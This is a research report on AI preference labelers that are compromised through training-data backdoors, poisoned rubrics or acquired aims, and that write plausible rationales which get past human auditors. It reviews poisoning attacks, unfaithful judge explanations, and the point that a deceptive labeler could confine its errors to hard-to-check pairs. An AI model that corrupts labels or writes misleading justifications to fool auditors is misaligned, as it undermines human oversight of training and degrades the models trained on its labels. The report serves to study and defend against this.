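# Persuasive justifications from a compromised AI labeler and their effect on human auditors

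## How AI models label preferences and how people check the labels

Language models learn much of their behavior from comparisons. A labeler records which of two answers to the same question is better, and training then pushes the model toward answers like the better one. At first, people made all of these comparisons. Language models now make many of them, often with a written reason for each verdict, and people check a sample. An AI labeler may be compromised, meaning that its verdicts are systematically wrong because of tampering, altered instructions or aims it picked up in training. Such a labeler could write reasons persuasive enough that the people checking its verdicts accept the wrong ones.

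### Preference labels and reward models

A preference label records which of two answers is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, since political positions change, and the user preferred that answer. The label records the preference but not the reason for it, which might have been accuracy, caution or length.

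Developers collect comparisons because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or safety rarely have a single correct form. But a set of labels covers only the answers that somebody compared. So developers use it to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

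P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the whole dataset.

Suppose a user owes $5,000 on a credit card at 24 percent annual interest, has $8,000 in a savings account that pays 4 percent, and asks whether to pay off the card from the savings. Answer A recommends doing so, explaining that it would save about $1,200 a year in card interest, give up about $200 in savings interest, and leave $3,000 for emergencies. Answer B recommends making minimum payments and leaving the savings alone. It explains what an emergency fund is for and sets out a month-by-month savings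 plan in an encouraging tone. Answer A is better because following B would cost the user about $1,000 in the first year.

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a σ(1) ≈ 73 percent chance that the label favors A. If the label favors A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the label wrongly favors B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction about 2.7 times as hard (0.73 against 0.27). A correct label favoring B would have the same effect, because the loss depends only on the scores and the label.

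In the last stage, reinforcement learning, developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. They subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may otherwise exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. When people supply the labels, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

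A wrong label therefore causes harm indirectly. Users will never read the label on the credit-card pair, but if many labels favor a reassuring plan over correct arithmetic, the reward model will learn to score reassurance highly, and the language model will learn to produce reassuring answers.

### Replacing the human labeler

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, keeps this process but has an AI model compare the replies. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the name in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They kept human labels for helpfulness but took every label for harmlessness from a language model. They gave the model a conversation, two possible replies marked (A) and (B), and a written principle for choosing between them, then recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. They wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison.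 One principle was to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers trained the reward model on the resulting 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human ones.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, compared AI and human labels directly, which that experiment did not. On summarization, human raters preferred the model trained on AI labels to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71 percent of the time, and the model trained on human labels 73 percent of the time. When raters compared the two trained models with each other, they preferred each about equally often. On harmless dialogue, they rated 88 percent of the AI-label model's replies harmless, compared with 76 percent for the human-label model.

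The AI labels matched the human choice on at most 78 percent of summary pairs and less often on dialogue. Lee and colleagues compared this with an estimate that people agree with one another on 73 to 77 percent of such pairs, though the comparison somewhat favors the AI because they had kept only pairs on which the human annotator was confident. Even a labeler that works as intended will disagree with a human reviewer on a fifth of the pairs or more, so a few bad labels do not stand out.

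AI feedback is now common practice. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) "a default method" in its February 2026 version. Price is much of the reason. A human preference label costs between one dollar and more than ten, while one from GPT-4o, now an old model, costs less than a cent. An AI produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, which *Helpful or Safe?* describes as a widely used open preference dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an effort to build better preference data, gave many models, including Claude-4-Sonnet, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, almost the same guideline that its human annotators followed.

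People still do some of the labeling, however. *Lecture 7*, a set of slides from Lambert's course on the same subject, notes that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that some researchers get the best results by sending hard pairs to people and the rest to a model. No study has mapped the right balance across subjects. The slides also give a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. This matters for auditing because errors that differ between annotators partly cancel in a large dataset, whereas a model that misjudges one credit-card question will probably misjudge similar questions in the same way. A compromised labeler is an extreme case of such bias.

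In a newer variant, the labeler checks a single answer against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria, instead of comparing answers. Its verdicts become the training reward without a separate reward model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a common set-up in which the labeler marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights. For the credit-card question, a rubric might give a weight of 5 to "compares the interest on the debt with the interest on the savings" and a weight of 1 to "encouraging tone". Answer A would earn 5/6 and Answer B 1/6. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents such rewards as interpretable and controllable, and a reviewer can see from the written criteria what the labeler was supposed to look for. But the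 verdicts may affect the model as soon as the labeler issues them, so a team that wants to audit them first has to build in a pause.

### Why labelers write a rationale

A rationale is the written reason an AI labeler gives for its label. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on models that judge other models' work, lists rationales among a judge's normal outputs, along with scores, rankings and preference decisions.

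Developers ask for rationales partly because they hope to get better labels. Lee and colleagues first asked the model to consider the coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality of two summaries and explain which was better. They then added the explanation to the original prompt and asked for the choice, so the model could draw on its reasoning when it chose a label. With short instructions, agreement with people rose from 76.1 to 77.5 percent on summaries, from 67.8 to 69.1 percent on helpfulness and from 69.4 to 70.6 percent on harmlessness. With detailed instructions, it rose by 0.6 points on summaries and hardly at all on the other two tasks. These effects are small and were measured on three to four thousand pairs per task.

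Bai and colleagues saw a clearer benefit for their larger models on 438 comparisons concerning helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But once the model had argued for one option, it gave that option a probability close to 1, and the researchers had to limit the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent to get good training results. Even so, Lambert reports that labelers now commonly explain their reasoning before they choose.

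The other attraction is that people can read a rationale. Bai and colleagues wanted reasoning in the labeling step to make the AI's decisions more transparent, and in at least one case written reasons have helped people find labeling errors. In late 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes annotation software, were looking through the highest-rated answers in UltraFeedback and noticed that some were poor. They compared the ratings with the AI's written critiques and found highly negative critiques of answers rated 10, the maximum. They narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples and reported it as a bug.

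The critiques exposed the error because they contradicted the ratings. The fault was accidental and had left the written reasons intact. A labeler that is wrong in a consistent way will give a rationale that agrees with its label, so its critiques can't be expected to expose the error in the same way.

In the credit-card pair, for example, the labeler could mark Answer B as better and say that it is well organized, explains the purpose of an emergency fund, offers a month-by-month plan and encourages without judging, whereas Answer A is brief and contains no plan. Every statement is true, so an auditor who checks the rationale line by line will find no mistake. But the rationale omits the comparison that decides which answer is better, 1,200 dollars of card interest against 200 dollars of savings interest, and Answer B's strengths are minor next to it.

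### What an auditor does

A team cannot read several hundred thousand labels, so it audits a sample, drawn at random or in fixed proportions from each type of prompt. For each item, the auditor sees the prompt, the two answers, the label and usually the rationale, then accepts or rejects the label. The team corrects or discards the rejected labels and uses the rejection rate to estimate the quality of the labels it did not sample.

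Published checks vary considerably in method. For *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), one annotator reviewed 500 labels from language-understanding datasets, randomly sampled from those that did not match AI judges' verdicts, and marked each as correct, wrong or ambiguous. The threshold for passing was lenient, requiring only that more than half the labels be correct. This procedure resembles the accept-or-reject audit because the annotator judged existing labels.

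Other researchers have people label the items themselves and then count how often the AI agrees. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity, had three annotators label 1,000 model responses using the same rubric as the AI judges. GPT-5.5 matched the majority label in 90.8 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 91.5 percent. *Contextual Candour* (2026), a study of how models should disclose sensitive information, found 80 percent agreement on a sample of only 30 pairs. Its annotators could not see the AI's verdict or which method had produced each answer. Both studies tested judges that produce research scores, rather than labelers that produce training data.

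An agreement rate is a useful figure, but it does not measure how well people catch errors once they have the label in front of them. That takes a count of four outcomes. Suppose that an auditor reviews 200 labels, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Label is right (180) | Label is wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor accepts | 171 correct acceptances | 6 false acceptances |
| Auditor rejects | 9 false rejections | 14 catches |

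The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong labels that the auditor accepts, here 6 out of 20, or 30 percent. The catch rate is the share that the auditor rejects, here 14 out of 20, or 70 percent, and the two rates always add up to 100 percent. Both rates use only the right-hand column. This auditor decided correctly on 185 of the 200 items, or 92.5 percent, which is only 2.5 percentage points more than the 90 percent they would have scored by accepting every label unread.

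Filling in the table requires knowing which labels are wrong without relying on the auditor. Experimenters can get this knowledge by using questions with known answers or by planting errors. In a working audit, the team has only the row totals, 177 acceptances and 23 rejections, and cannot calculate the catch rate from them.

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than one's own checking would justify. Its measurable result is over-reliance, which means following that output when it is wrong.

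In the credit-card case, an auditor who works out the interest before looking at the label will reject the label. An auditor who reads the label and the rationale first will check whether Answer B is organized, practical and kind. It is all three, so the auditor may never work out the interest.

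## The steps from a compromised labeler to an accepted wrong label

A compromised labeler can use its rationales to change a trained model only if four conditions hold together:

1. Something has corrupted the labeler's verdicts, so that it repeatedly gets a certain kind of comparison wrong.
2. The labeler can write a plausible rationale for a wrong verdict.
3. Auditors who read the rationale accept more wrong labels than they would without it.
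4. Enough wrong labels remain in the training data to change the model.

If any condition fails, the justification cannot lead the auditor to accept the wrong label. For example, the wrong ratings in UltraFeedback had no plausible rationale. In the credit-card case, an auditor who works out the interest before reading the rationale will not be swayed by it.

A rationale can sway auditors only on the labels they read. Suppose a labeler produces 100,000 labels, of which 5,000 are wrong, and auditors read a random 2,000. The sample will contain about 100 of the wrong labels, so even perfect auditors would remove only about 100 and leave about 4,900. The audit protects the training data mainly through the team's response to a high rejection rate, such as discarding the whole batch or replacing the labeler. Persuasive rationales therefore cause harm mainly by lowering the rejection rate, which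 makes the whole batch look clean.

### How a labeler's verdicts become corrupted

An attacker can compromise a labeler by tampering with its training. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered part of the training data of small judge models so that they would favor answers containing a hidden signal, which the attacker's model had learned to produce. When the judge compared two answers, as a preference labeler does, altering 10 percent of its training examples raised the attacker's win rate from 22.5 to 95 percent. Altering 1 percent worked about as well.

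That attack required full control over which examples to alter, and in the pairwise test it worked with only one of three kinds of signal. An attacker acting as a dishonest annotator, who could alter examples but not choose which ones entered the training set, gained nothing from the same signal (the win rate was 27.5 percent before and 25 percent after). The successful attack also lowered the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers from 79 to 54 percent, so a comparison with a trusted labeler would probably have exposed the attack.

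Editing the rubric is simpler, because it changes the verdicts without touching the model. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, studied edits that pass the usual check. Developers normally approve a rubric by testing the labeler on a benchmark, a set of comparisons for which they already have human choices, and then use it on other material. Write Agr(R, D) for the share of comparisons in dataset D on which a labeler using rubric R matches the reference labels. Rubric-induced preference drift occurs when an edit from R to R′ satisfies both

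Agr(R′, benchmark) ≥ Agr(R, benchmark) − ε

Agr(R′, target) < Agr(R, target) − τ

where the target is the new material, ε is a small tolerance and τ is the smallest drop that counts as drift.

The rubric edits had their largest effect on harmlessness, where the labeler's accuracy rose from 68.6 to 70.6 percent on the benchmark but fell from 82.6 to 54.7 percent, close to chance, on the target. On helpfulness, the largest fall in target accuracy was from 61.9 to 52.4 percent, again with a slight gain on the benchmark. Two other models also became less accurate on the target when given the edited rubrics. Reading the rubrics would not have helped much to catch this, because people in blind comparisons tended to favor the edited rubrics over the originals, although each setting had only 30 comparisons.

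Ding and colleagues add that limited spot-checking is unlikely to reveal the drift. Their evidence for this is weaker, since the people in the study compared rubrics, not labels. A labeler whose accuracy on the target pairs has fallen from 83 to 55 percent should look bad to anyone who independently judges even a modest sample of them. The drift did not show up on the benchmark because the benchmark covered different material. An auditor's chance of noticing it depends on whether they judge each pair independently or start from the labeler's verdict and reasons.

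Some standard precautions helped a little. Taking a majority vote among three judge models recovered only 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points of lost accuracy, presumably because the same rubric misled all three. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark recovered more in most settings, but none of the 27.9 points lost in the worst one.

A labeler may also pick up a bias during its own training, which requires neither an attacker nor any aim on the labeler's part. For example, if it came to favor its own writing, it would tend to err when comparing its own answer with a better one by a person, and those errors would all favor its own answers.

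*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) provides evidence about a model's aims. While reading transcripts of standard behavioral evaluations, Højmark and Newman, of the AI safety lab Apollo Research, noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. Nobody had prompted it to, and the test environments did not mention training. The researchers guess that the behavior came from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

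This kind of reasoning matters for labeling because the purpose of a preference label is to shape another model. A labeler that reasons this way and has aims its developers would reject could use its labels to pass those aims on. The transcripts do not establish that this happens. The goals GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting in them were ones it apparently assumed its developers shared, and the evaluations did not test labeling.

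### Labelers that mislead and labelers that are merely wrong

The rubric experiment shows that a labeler can be corrupted without either model involved aiming to mislead anyone. An attacker had arranged the feedback given to the model that rewrote the rubrics. That model had instructions to improve the rubrics and no information that some of the feedback was false. The labeler then applied the new criteria as written.

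A labeler's accuracy can also fall without an attacker. For comparison, Ding and colleagues optimized a rubric only for its benchmark score, as a developer might do in good faith. Accuracy on the target fell by between 0.9 and 4.7 points in three of four settings and rose by 2.4 points in the fourth. These changes were smaller and less consistent than those from deliberate attacks, but the largest was big enough to matter.

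An auditor may be unable to tell an honestly mistaken labeler from a deliberately deceptive one. In the credit-card case, a labeler that overvalues detailed plans and one that deliberately spreads bad financial advice could both praise Answer B for its month-by-month savings schedule. The auditor might read the same text and make the same decision in both cases. Experiments in which an AI is honestly mistaken are therefore relevant to deliberate deception, at least for estimating how often a person accepts a given wrong label with a given rationale.

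The experiments are less informative about where the errors will fall. A biased labeler errs wherever its bias applies, including on easy pairs where an auditor will notice. A labeler that intends to mislead could confine its errors to pairs that are hard to check, so auditors would catch fewer of them than the average catch rate in experiments suggests. Intent also matters after an error is discovered. A team can correct a bad rubric and relabel the affected pairs, but evidence of deception would cast doubt on every label from that model. The team can't tell from the rationale which case it is facing, because the rationale may not contain the real reason for the label.

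How a labeler was corrupted partly determines whether it can write a plausible rationale. Tong and colleagues flipped only the scores in the training data, so they suspected that the tampered judge's written feedback might contradict its inflated scores. They gave both to a larger model and asked it to flag contradictions. It flagged between 26 and 66 percent of the tampered cases, depending on the signal, and 77.5 percent of the untouched ones, so they concluded that the mismatch was undetectable.

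The published prompt makes this conclusion doubtful. Under its instructions, the checking model should answer "yes" when feedback and score contradict each other, but in its worked examples the answer is "yes" for feedback that matches the score and "no" for feedback that does not. If the model followed the examples, the figures must be read in reverse, and it caught between 34 and 74 percent of the tampered cases and wrongly flagged 22.5 percent of the untouched ones. In that case, crude tampering often leaves a mismatch that a reader could find, much as in UltraFeedback. Editing the rubric leaves no such mismatch, because a labeler that follows a bad criterion can accurately cite it as its reason.

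### From wrong labels to a changed model

The first studies of corrupted preference data focused on human annotators. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) assumes that the attacker is an annotator who contributes some of the prompts and labels. It presents this as realistic because preference datasets are large and hard to curate. The corrupted labels then change how the reward model scores answers that the annotator never saw. A compromised AI labeler could have far more influence than one annotator, because it may supply every label of a given type, as the AI did for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*.

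The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. *RLHFPoison* (2023) tried to make a trained model write longer answers, and found that flipping selected labels was much more effective than flipping labels at random. On test questions that began with a chosen word, the model trained on the selected flips wrote a longer answer than an untampered model 70 percent of the time. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) used corrupted preference data to make models express a chosen sentiment about a chosen subject, and succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of subject and sentiment. In both studies the wrong labels consistently favored one kind of answer, as a biased AI labeler's would.

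Ding and colleagues tested how rubric drift affects training. They trained small language models directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, and used a different AI model to compare the results. Models trained on labels from the edited rubric won 24 to 43 percent of comparisons against models trained on labels from the original rubric, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The models trained on the edited rubric's labels were often no better than the model before this training, and sometimes worse. In one example, the edited rubric treated refusing to engage as the safest choice, and the trained model began to refuse harmless requests.

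The damage appeared even when the researchers trained and tested only on benchmark material, where the labeler was about as accurate as before. In that setting, the models trained with the edited rubric won 43 percent of comparisons on helpfulness and 34 percent on harmlessness. Two sets of labels with the same number of errors can affect a model differently if the errors in one set are scattered and those in the other lean in the same direction. An audit that reports only an error rate would rate the two sets equally.

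These results establish that corrupted labels can change a model once they are in the training data, but not how many wrong labels a present-day training run can safely contain. Ding and colleagues trained language models with two and eight billion parameters, and the amount of corruption needed probably varies with the data and the behavior. More importantly for this report, nobody in these experiments reviewed the labels alongside the labeler's reasons.

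### How the available experiments differ from an audit

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested the whole process, from a compromised labeler through real auditors to a model trained on the preference labels those auditors accepted. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works on the security of AI judges and reviewed 45 of them. None of their five categories, which include attacks on judges, attacks that use judges and defenses that rely on judges, is about people checking a judge's labels. The evidence for the threat therefore has to come from experiments on separate steps, and the evidence about the auditor's step comes mostly from research done for other purposes.

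*Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) includes an experiment close to this case, in which annotators saw a model's label with an explanation and rated the explanation. They rated explanations for correct labels differently from explanations for wrong ones, both early and late in the model's training. So people do not automatically accept whatever reason accompanies a label. But the system in the experiment was learning from the annotators' feedback, whereas a compromised labeler fluently defends a label that is already corrupted.

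Most experiments use questions with known right answers, but many preference comparisons have no such answer. Even careful people disagree on roughly a quarter of summary comparisons, so an auditor who doubts a label can easily attribute the doubt to a difference in taste and accept the label. A rationale probably influences auditors more on these contested comparisons than on factual questions, although some of the contested labels will also be less clearly wrong.

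The participants are often lay people who spend a short session on an unfamiliar task. Professional auditors have guidelines and practice, and may know the subject, which should help them. But they also review far more items, under deadlines and perhaps after a long run of finding no errors. It is unclear whether they would catch more or fewer wrong labels than the participants do.

Experiments and audits also differ in their error rates. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), a study of how people judge an image classifier, varied the share of wrong classifications and found that people rated these errors differently at a 3 percent error rate than at 30 or 60 percent. Results from an experiment with many planted errors may therefore not carry over to an audit where errors are rare.

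Wrong labels can be very rare in ordinary audits. For *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), two researchers checked 79 explanations for one property and 59 for another without seeing an AI judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge 96 to 100 percent of the time. On the second property, factual support, almost every explanation belonged in the same category, so a reviewer who marked them all "supported" without reading them would have scored nearly as well. An auditor who rarely finds an error has little reason to suspect the next label, whereas participants in experiments with frequent planted errors soon learn to look for them. Catch rates in those experiments are therefore probably higher than in an ordinary audit.

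## Why a rationale need not show the reason for a label

A rationale is plausible if it convinces a reader or resembles the reasons a person would give. It is faithful if it accurately describes how the labeler reached its verdict. An auditor can judge plausibility by reading the rationale, but judging faithfulness requires knowing what happened inside the labeler.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a model can report its real reasoning accurately and still be wrong, and can also give a convincing account that leaves out what drove its answer. In the credit-card case, praise for Answer B's month-by-month plan would faithfully explain the wrong verdict if the labeler overvalues detailed plans, but not if the labeler chose B to spread bad financial advice.

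### How a model can argue for a verdict it has already reached

Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model generates an explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to how it reached that answer. If the label comes first, the model only has to write a rationale that fits it, and most of the answers being labeled have some merit to mention.

Labelers now commonly explain before they choose, but the model may have settled on a verdict before it starts writing the explanation. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models yes-or-no questions and recorded their activations, the network's internal numerical states, just before the written reasoning began. They trained a simple classifier to predict the final answer from those activations. On questions about anachronisms, social behavior and sports, it scored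 above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning improved the models' accuracy most. A labeler that calculates the credit-card interest may therefore depend more on its written reasoning than one that reacts to tone.

Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations toward the opposite answer while the models were writing. The models often switched answers, and their reasoning went wrong in two main ways. Sometimes they invented a fact, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times they stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow. These models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. A reasoning model tested separately switched much less often, so the result may be weaker for the models that now do most labeling.

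In an earlier study, *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) chose the answers that models had to defend. For each of 500 commonsense questions, they picked a wrong answer only slightly worse than the right one and asked commercial models of the time to argue for it. They used the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. Human raters scored how convincing each wrong answer was, as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 for ChatGPT's.

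Only GPT-4's increase is large, and even that should be interpreted cautiously. The wrong answers were the same for all three models, but the ratings before any explanation ranged from 2.96 to 3.74, so differences between groups of raters were at least as large as the effect. Three AI evaluators gave mixed results on the same questions. Vicuna-33B's average rose from 1.64 to 3.01 and WizardLM-70B's from 3.35 to 3.70, while Mixtral-8x7B's barely changed. None of their scores correlated significantly with the human scores.

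Some wrong verdicts are also hard to defend. In a separate task on whether one sentence follows from another, Ajwani and colleagues found it almost impossible for people or models to argue sensibly that a sentence contradicted another when it followed from it. They tested only the milder error of calling the relationship neutral. A compromised labeler would have the same difficulty defending a plainly absurd answer over the other answer in a pair.

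On less clear-cut questions, one model can argue for either side. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue both for and against the same answers to 100 commonsense questions. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued for "bedroom" by describing it as a private space, and against it by describing it as a space that many households share. Across 3,000 human ratings on a five-point scale, supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by about 0.45 points on average, and opposing arguments lowered the ratings of right answers by more than a point. Supporting arguments also slightly lowered the ratings of right answers.

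An explanation can come from a different model than the one that gave the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had DeepSeek V3 justify answers from DeepSeek R1, and found that the justifications made people more likely to accept R1's answers, whether right or wrong. The justifications could hardly have been faithful to R1's reasoning, since V3 had no part in producing the answers.

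### Testing judges with irrelevant labels

In these experiments, researchers told a model which answer to defend. A labeler instead chooses its own verdict, and its rationale may or may not reflect what influenced that choice. Researchers can rarely observe the whole process, but they can change something that should not affect the verdict and see whether the verdict or the explanation changes.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, built a test on this idea. Let X be the texts that a judge compares, C an irrelevant cue such as a note about who wrote them, r the verdict and e the explanation. The judge is cue-invariant if, with X held fixed,

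Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

where φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches the cue. The first equation requires the cue to leave the probability of each verdict unchanged, and a judge that violates it shows outcome anchoring. The second requires the cue to leave the explanation unchanged on average, and a judge that violates it shows rationale anchoring. A judge can show rationale anchoring while its verdict stays the same, if it rewrites its reasons to suit the cue.

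Most of the tests used pairs of summaries that one language model had written as paraphrases of each other. When two people checked 100 pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. The judges saw each pair under five conditions:

- **Blind:** no cue.
- **Truth:** one summary labeled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software that extracts sentences.
- **Flip:** the same labels, inverted.
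- **Placebo:** a credible-looking badge that carried no information.
- **Reveal-after:** inverted labels first, then the original ones.

The names "truth" and "flip" fit pairs in which one summary came from each kind of system. For the paraphrases, they only refer to two opposite ways of assigning the labels.

The judges were five ordinary models with seven to nine billion parameters. Nobody had sabotaged them or given them a reason to mislead. With a standard prompt asking for a verdict and a short explanation, they preferred the first summary this many times out of 1,000:

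| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Without labels, the judges split nearly evenly between paraphrases, as they should. With labels, most of them strongly favored one side. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with 1,000 pairs per judge, shifts of 30 to 50 percentage points are far too large to be sampling noise, so the first equation clearly does not hold.

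Why it fails is less clear. All five judges still preferred the first summary after the labels were inverted, though they should have switched if they simply favored whichever summary carried the language-model label. The paper describes this result in one place as following the misleading labels and in another as moving against them. The safest reading is that the presence of labels changed the verdicts, but the experiment does not show why.

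The standard prompt allowed a tie, but in all four of these conditions the judges picked a winner between near-identical texts every time and wrote a few sentences to justify it. In the reveal-after condition, they changed between 76 and 85 percent of their verdicts once they saw the original labels, and then had to justify the opposite choice about the same texts. A prompt that made judges record their evidence before giving a verdict largely removed the effect of the labels, mostly because the judges then called the pairs ties.

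The evidence for rationale anchoring is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues measured how often the explanation's wording was closer to a description of the favored label than to its opposite when the verdict matched the blind one. Mistral scored about 0.43, Llama between 0.25 and 0.35, and the other three at most 0.10. But an explanation unrelated to either label might score about 0.5, and the paper defines no equivalent score for explanations written blind. The figures therefore rank the judges but don't establish that the labels changed the wording of their explanations.

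The paper also reports that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). Under the paper's formula, 0.75 would mean the two explanations were close to opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe of two justifications for the same verdict. The explanations may well have changed, but probably by less than reported.

### Influences that the rationale leaves out

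*Faithful or Fabricated?* shows that irrelevant cues can change verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) measured whether judges mention such cues in their reasons. Six models compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, giving a verdict and a brief reason each time. The researchers attached an invented description to each text, such as its date or its author's education, then swapped the descriptions within each pair.

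Swapping the dates 1950 and 2025 moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices on the creative texts by 71 percentage points and GPT-4o's choices on the factual questions by 30 points. Neither model mentioned the date in any of its reasons. Even if a recent answer to a factual question deserves more trust, a judge that relied on the date for that reason could have included it in its rationale.

Some judges mentioned such cues more often. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57 percent of its reasons on factual questions, where swapping them moved its choices by 32 points. On creative texts, the swap moved its choices by 29 points, but it mentioned the dates in only 5 percent of its reasons. It also cited the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its reasons on factual questions, although swapping that cue moved its choices by only 3 points. A rationale can therefore omit a factor that affected the choice or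 cite one that had little effect. These six models are now old, and current labelers may respond less to such cues, so the general pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

Asking a model why it gave an answer does not reliably reveal what influenced it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, on which Einstein almost always appears. They then edited the model's reasoning to include a reason for leaving out the expected item. The models left it out in 56 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the model and the reason. When the researchers asked why, the models often gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting a range of fields.

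| Model | Admitted an openly hostile reason | Admitted a reasonable-sounding one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

These rates are somewhat too low because the researchers asked the question after every altered run, including those in which the model had kept the item and had no omission to explain. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the item in 26 percent of runs with the hostile reason and 44 percent of runs with the other reason. Hao and colleagues call the behavior concealment, but the omissions do not establish that the models intended to hide anything.

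Models disclose more in their reasoning than in the answer text that users normally see. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the answer texts. Keyword search is a crude measure, but the gap is large. A rationale in a labeling dataset is more like the answer text than the reasoning.

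Reading the full reasoning may not be enough either. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) examines cases where a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. In some, the hint had changed the answer, and in others the model would have given the same answer anyway. A classifier trained on the model's activations at the end of its reasoning distinguished these cases better than GPT-5 nano, a small model, did by reading the reasoning. A team that runs its own labeler could try this, but an auditor with only the written rationale could not.

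### Checking the credit-card rationale

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating such explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, instead of as reports of how the model decided. This suits an auditor, who has to decide whether the label is right and may never learn why the labeler chose it. But checking an argument is useful only if the result bears on the label. In the credit-card case, the labeler's stated claims do not:

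| Claim | How to check it | True even though Answer A is better? |
|---|---|---|
| B is well organized | Read B (partly a matter of taste) | Yes |
| B explains the purpose of an emergency fund | Read B | Yes |
| B offers a month-by-month plan | Read B | Yes |
| B encourages without judging | Read B (partly a matter of taste) | Yes |
| A is brief and contains no plan | Read A | Yes |
| B leaves the user better off (never stated) | Compare the interest | No |

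The five claims describe the two texts, which are the same whichever label is attached. A labeler that correctly preferred Answer A could agree with all five, so confirming them does not help an auditor decide between the labels.

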